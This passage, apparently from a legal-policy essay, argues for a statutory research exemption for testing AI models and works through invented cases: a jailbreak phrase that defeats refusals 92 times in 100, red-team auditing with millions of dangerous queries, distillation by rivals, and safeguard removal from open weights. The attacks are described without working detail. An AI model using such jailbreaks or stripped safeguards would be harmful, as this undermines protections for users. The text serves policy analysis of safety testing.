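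The second sentence of subsection (3) applies to free uses as well as commercial ones, because even a free distilled model takes customers from the original. A distilled model may also be more dangerous. 虎嗅网's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that American policymakers worry it may not keep the original's safeguards. However, the sentence only withdraws protection. To stop the other uses, the exclusive right itself has to cover models trained on another model's outputs.

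Misusing the results later does not make the original test unlawful. HackerOne similarly says that a company should not withdraw its promise after the research is done unless there is clear evidence of bad faith. It also says a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and subsection (5) gives that decision to a court.

### Five cases

The five cases are invented. The comparison of the rules assumes that Congress has created an exclusive right to copy, run, query and alter a trained model, to train another model on its outputs, and to use the result. Each patent rule then applies to that right as it would to a patent.

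A university downloads an open-weight model, copies it to 32 rented processors and runs 200,000 prompts through it. It trains 40 probes on the recorded activations, looking for one that predicts when the model is about to give a false answer. The licence forbids using the model to improve other models. Paragraph (a) protects the university as long as the study reports how the probes perform on this model, and the clause overrides the licence term. The clause also protects the cloud company that rents out the processors. If the university later builds the best probe into a monitoring product, that is a separate use that needs the owner's permission.

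An auditor works for a bank that must file a safety report under a federal law before it lets a closed model advise customers. The auditor takes 2,000 dangerous requests, writes each in 20 ways, translates each version into 10 languages and sends each translation five times, because the model's replies vary:

2,000 × 20 × 10 × 5 = 2,000,000 queries

The auditor needs two million queries because some faults are rare. If the model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 queries on average, a test of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of finding one. Two million should produce about 20. Paragraph (b) therefore protects the full test. The developer limits each customer to 50,000 queries a day, so the test would take 40 days. A court would probably treat that limit as a reasonable security condition if it applies to every customer, but not if the developer introduced it to slow the auditor down.

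A start-up sends 5,000 prompts a month to each of nine models and sells the safety scores to 200 subscribers for $3,000 a year each. A tenth model grades the 45,000 replies. Paragraph (a) protects the tests of the nine models, but not the use of the tenth, because the start-up is not trying to learn anything about the grader. Subsection (3) lets the start-up sell the scores. When it uses the grader, the start-up has to follow the owner's terms like any other customer.

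A rival collects 500,000 replies from a closed coding model and trains its own model on them. It publishes a six-page paper on how coding ability passes from one model to another. Its records show that 20,000 replies were enough to measure the effect, and that the other 480,000 only made the new model better at coding. The clause protects at most the first 20,000, and it does not protect the use of the new model in a product. The timing of the queries may also help the owner's case. LegisLetter's *H.R. 8283* explains that, under the House bill, officials could consider whether the queries matched a competitor's schedule for developing a model, and a judge could consider this too.

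An independent researcher who played no part in leaking a closed model's weights downloads them from a file-sharing site. After three weeks she finds a short phrase that makes the model answer 92 out of 100 dangerous requests it would otherwise refuse. She wants to publish a warning and has no regulatory filing to make. The clause does not protect her, because she did not have lawful access.

| Case | Sample clause | *Madey* test | European formula | Section 271(e)(1) |
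|---|---|---|---|---|
| University, 40 probes | Exempt | Not exempt: the university's ordinary business | Probably exempt | Not exempt: no filing |
| Auditor, two million queries | Exempt | Not exempt: commercial | Exempt on the German reading, doubtful on the British | Exempt |
| Start-up, nine models and a grader | Exempt for the nine, not for the grader | Not exempt: commercial | The same as the sample clause, with some doubt in Britain | Not exempt, unless a client needs the test for a federal filing |
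| Rival, 500,000 outputs | Exempt for what the findings needed at most, and for no other use | Not exempt: commercial | Unclear | Not exempt: no filing |
| Researcher, leaked weights | Not exempt | Not exempt: practical aim | Exempt, though a trade secret claim remains | Not exempt: no filing |

The British doubts about the auditor and the start-up come from *Monsanto*, which held that the exemption does not cover tests meant only to satisfy someone else. The auditor gathers information for an official body, and some of the start-up's subscribers may only want confirmation that a model is safe.

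*Madey* gives the same result in all five cases, so it cannot distinguish the auditor from the rival. Section 271(e)(1) can, but it would stop protecting the auditor if the bank's duty to file came from a state law. The European formula is the closest to the sample clause, but it is more favorable to the researcher with leaked weights because it does not depend on how an experimenter obtained the invention.

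### Two cases the clause handles badly

The rival in the example kept records that proved the owner's case. A better-advised rival would choose a research question that might really need 500,000 replies, such as how coding ability changes as a student model sees more examples. It could then keep the trained model on its own servers and use it to write practice problems for its next product. The owner would have to prove this use but has no way to see it.

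A drafter could add a stricter rule for competitors:

> (6) A person who develops models in competition with the owner may train another model under subsection (1)(a) only after filing a research plan with the regulator. That person must keep the new model separate from product development and prove, from access records, that it had no other use.

This redraft would make a sham study much harder to hide, because the rival would have to commit to a question in advance and account for the model afterwards. But AI companies also do useful safety research on competitors' models, and the rule would burden all of it. A large company can assign separate staff and computers, but a company with ten engineers probably can't, so it would have to give up this kind of experiment. The rule also reverses part of subsection (5), since even an honest company could lose its protection through poor record-keeping.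 And it would not stop engineers from remembering what they had learned.

The researcher with leaked weights exposes the opposite problem. Criminals can download the same file, and a warning about the phrase could help everyone defend against them. Refusing her protection does nothing to get the weights back. The condition of lawful access is there to discourage theft, but she did not steal anything. A second redraft could protect her:

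> (7) A person who took no part in a leak may run and inspect leaked weights that the public can already obtain, for research under subsection (1)(a). The person must notify the regulator before starting, must not pass on the weights, and must delete them if the regulator orders it.

The drawback is that a thief could post stolen weights on a public site and have an associate register as a researcher the next day. The owner would have to prove the connection between them. Some owners would also find it harder to persuade a court to order everyone with a copy to delete it. A legislature that finds this too risky could let only a government laboratory study leaked weights and require it to consider outside researchers' suggestions. That would be safer for the owner but slower, and the laboratory might not follow up an important suggestion.

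### Objections to the exemption

AI developers can object that people who copy models could misuse any research exemption. They are partly right, because the clause would give a distiller an argument it doesn't have now. A cap on the number of queries would restrict the wrong people, since the auditor sends four times as many queries as the rival. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that about 24,000 fake accounts had exchanged 16 million messages with its Claude models, as 虎嗅网 reports, an average of about 670 per account. A limit of 10,000 messages per account would have stopped the auditor but not the typical fake account.

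The clause relies on the difference between learning about a model and using what came out of it. This should work well once a distilled model is on sale, because the original model's owner can examine the product and ask a court for the training records. It works badly while the distilled model stays inside a company, and subsection (6) reduces that weakness but cannot remove it.

Developers could also object that the exemption would make weights less secure. It does not require anyone to hand over weights, and it does not protect anyone who breaks in to get them. The main risk is that laboratories would share weights with each other. If a laboratory removes a model's safeguards and sends the altered weights to five others for checking, a thief could steal them from five more places. This adds little danger if the model is open-weight, since anyone can already download the original and alter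 it. If the model is closed, the laboratory would have to follow the security conditions under which it received the weights, which might forbid sharing them.

The sample clause lets the tester publish a method of attack immediately, which can also help attackers before the developer has fixed the fault. A legislature could borrow the EU code of practice's delay of up to 30 business days, unless the developer does nothing or the public needs an urgent warning.

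Another objection is that the exemption would weaken the incentive to build models. A sponsor of the October 2026 distillation bill told Johnson that it is "incredibly expensive" for American AI companies to stay ahead. That expense is a good reason to stop competitors from copying a model, but the sample clause leaves the owner's rights against competitors mostly intact. Testers would still pay to use hosted models. At one cent a query, the auditor's test would bring the developer $20,000. A developer may lose far more when someone publishes a serious fault, but the law should not protect sales that depend on buyers not knowing about the fault.

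Overriding licence terms could have a more serious effect on open-weight models. A developer may be willing to publish weights only because its licence forbids removing the safeguards. If researchers can ignore that term, the developer might not publish its next model, and researchers would lose more than they gained from the exemption. The effect may be small, since people with bad intentions ignore the licence anyway. But no evidence shows how developers would respond, so a legislature should review the rule after a few years.

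The objection that an exemption is useless without access is largely correct for closed models, because the developer can still close the tester's account. The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers give two examples. In one, a team studying jailbreak prompts ran only a small experiment because repeated attempts could get its accounts suspended. In the other, a company banned a researcher who had shown that its image generator readily produced copyrighted pictures, and then banned the new accounts he opened.

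A further subsection could forbid an owner to suspend or restrict an account because of exempt work. But automated abuse detection can't reliably distinguish a red team from an attacker, so the owner would need to be able to suspend accounts before investigating. The statute could require a person to review each suspension within five working days and restore the account if the tester produces a plan that fits the clause. This would help testers who already have accounts, but interpretability researchers who want a closed model's weights would still need a separate law requiring the developer to provide access, probably on a secure site the developer does not control.
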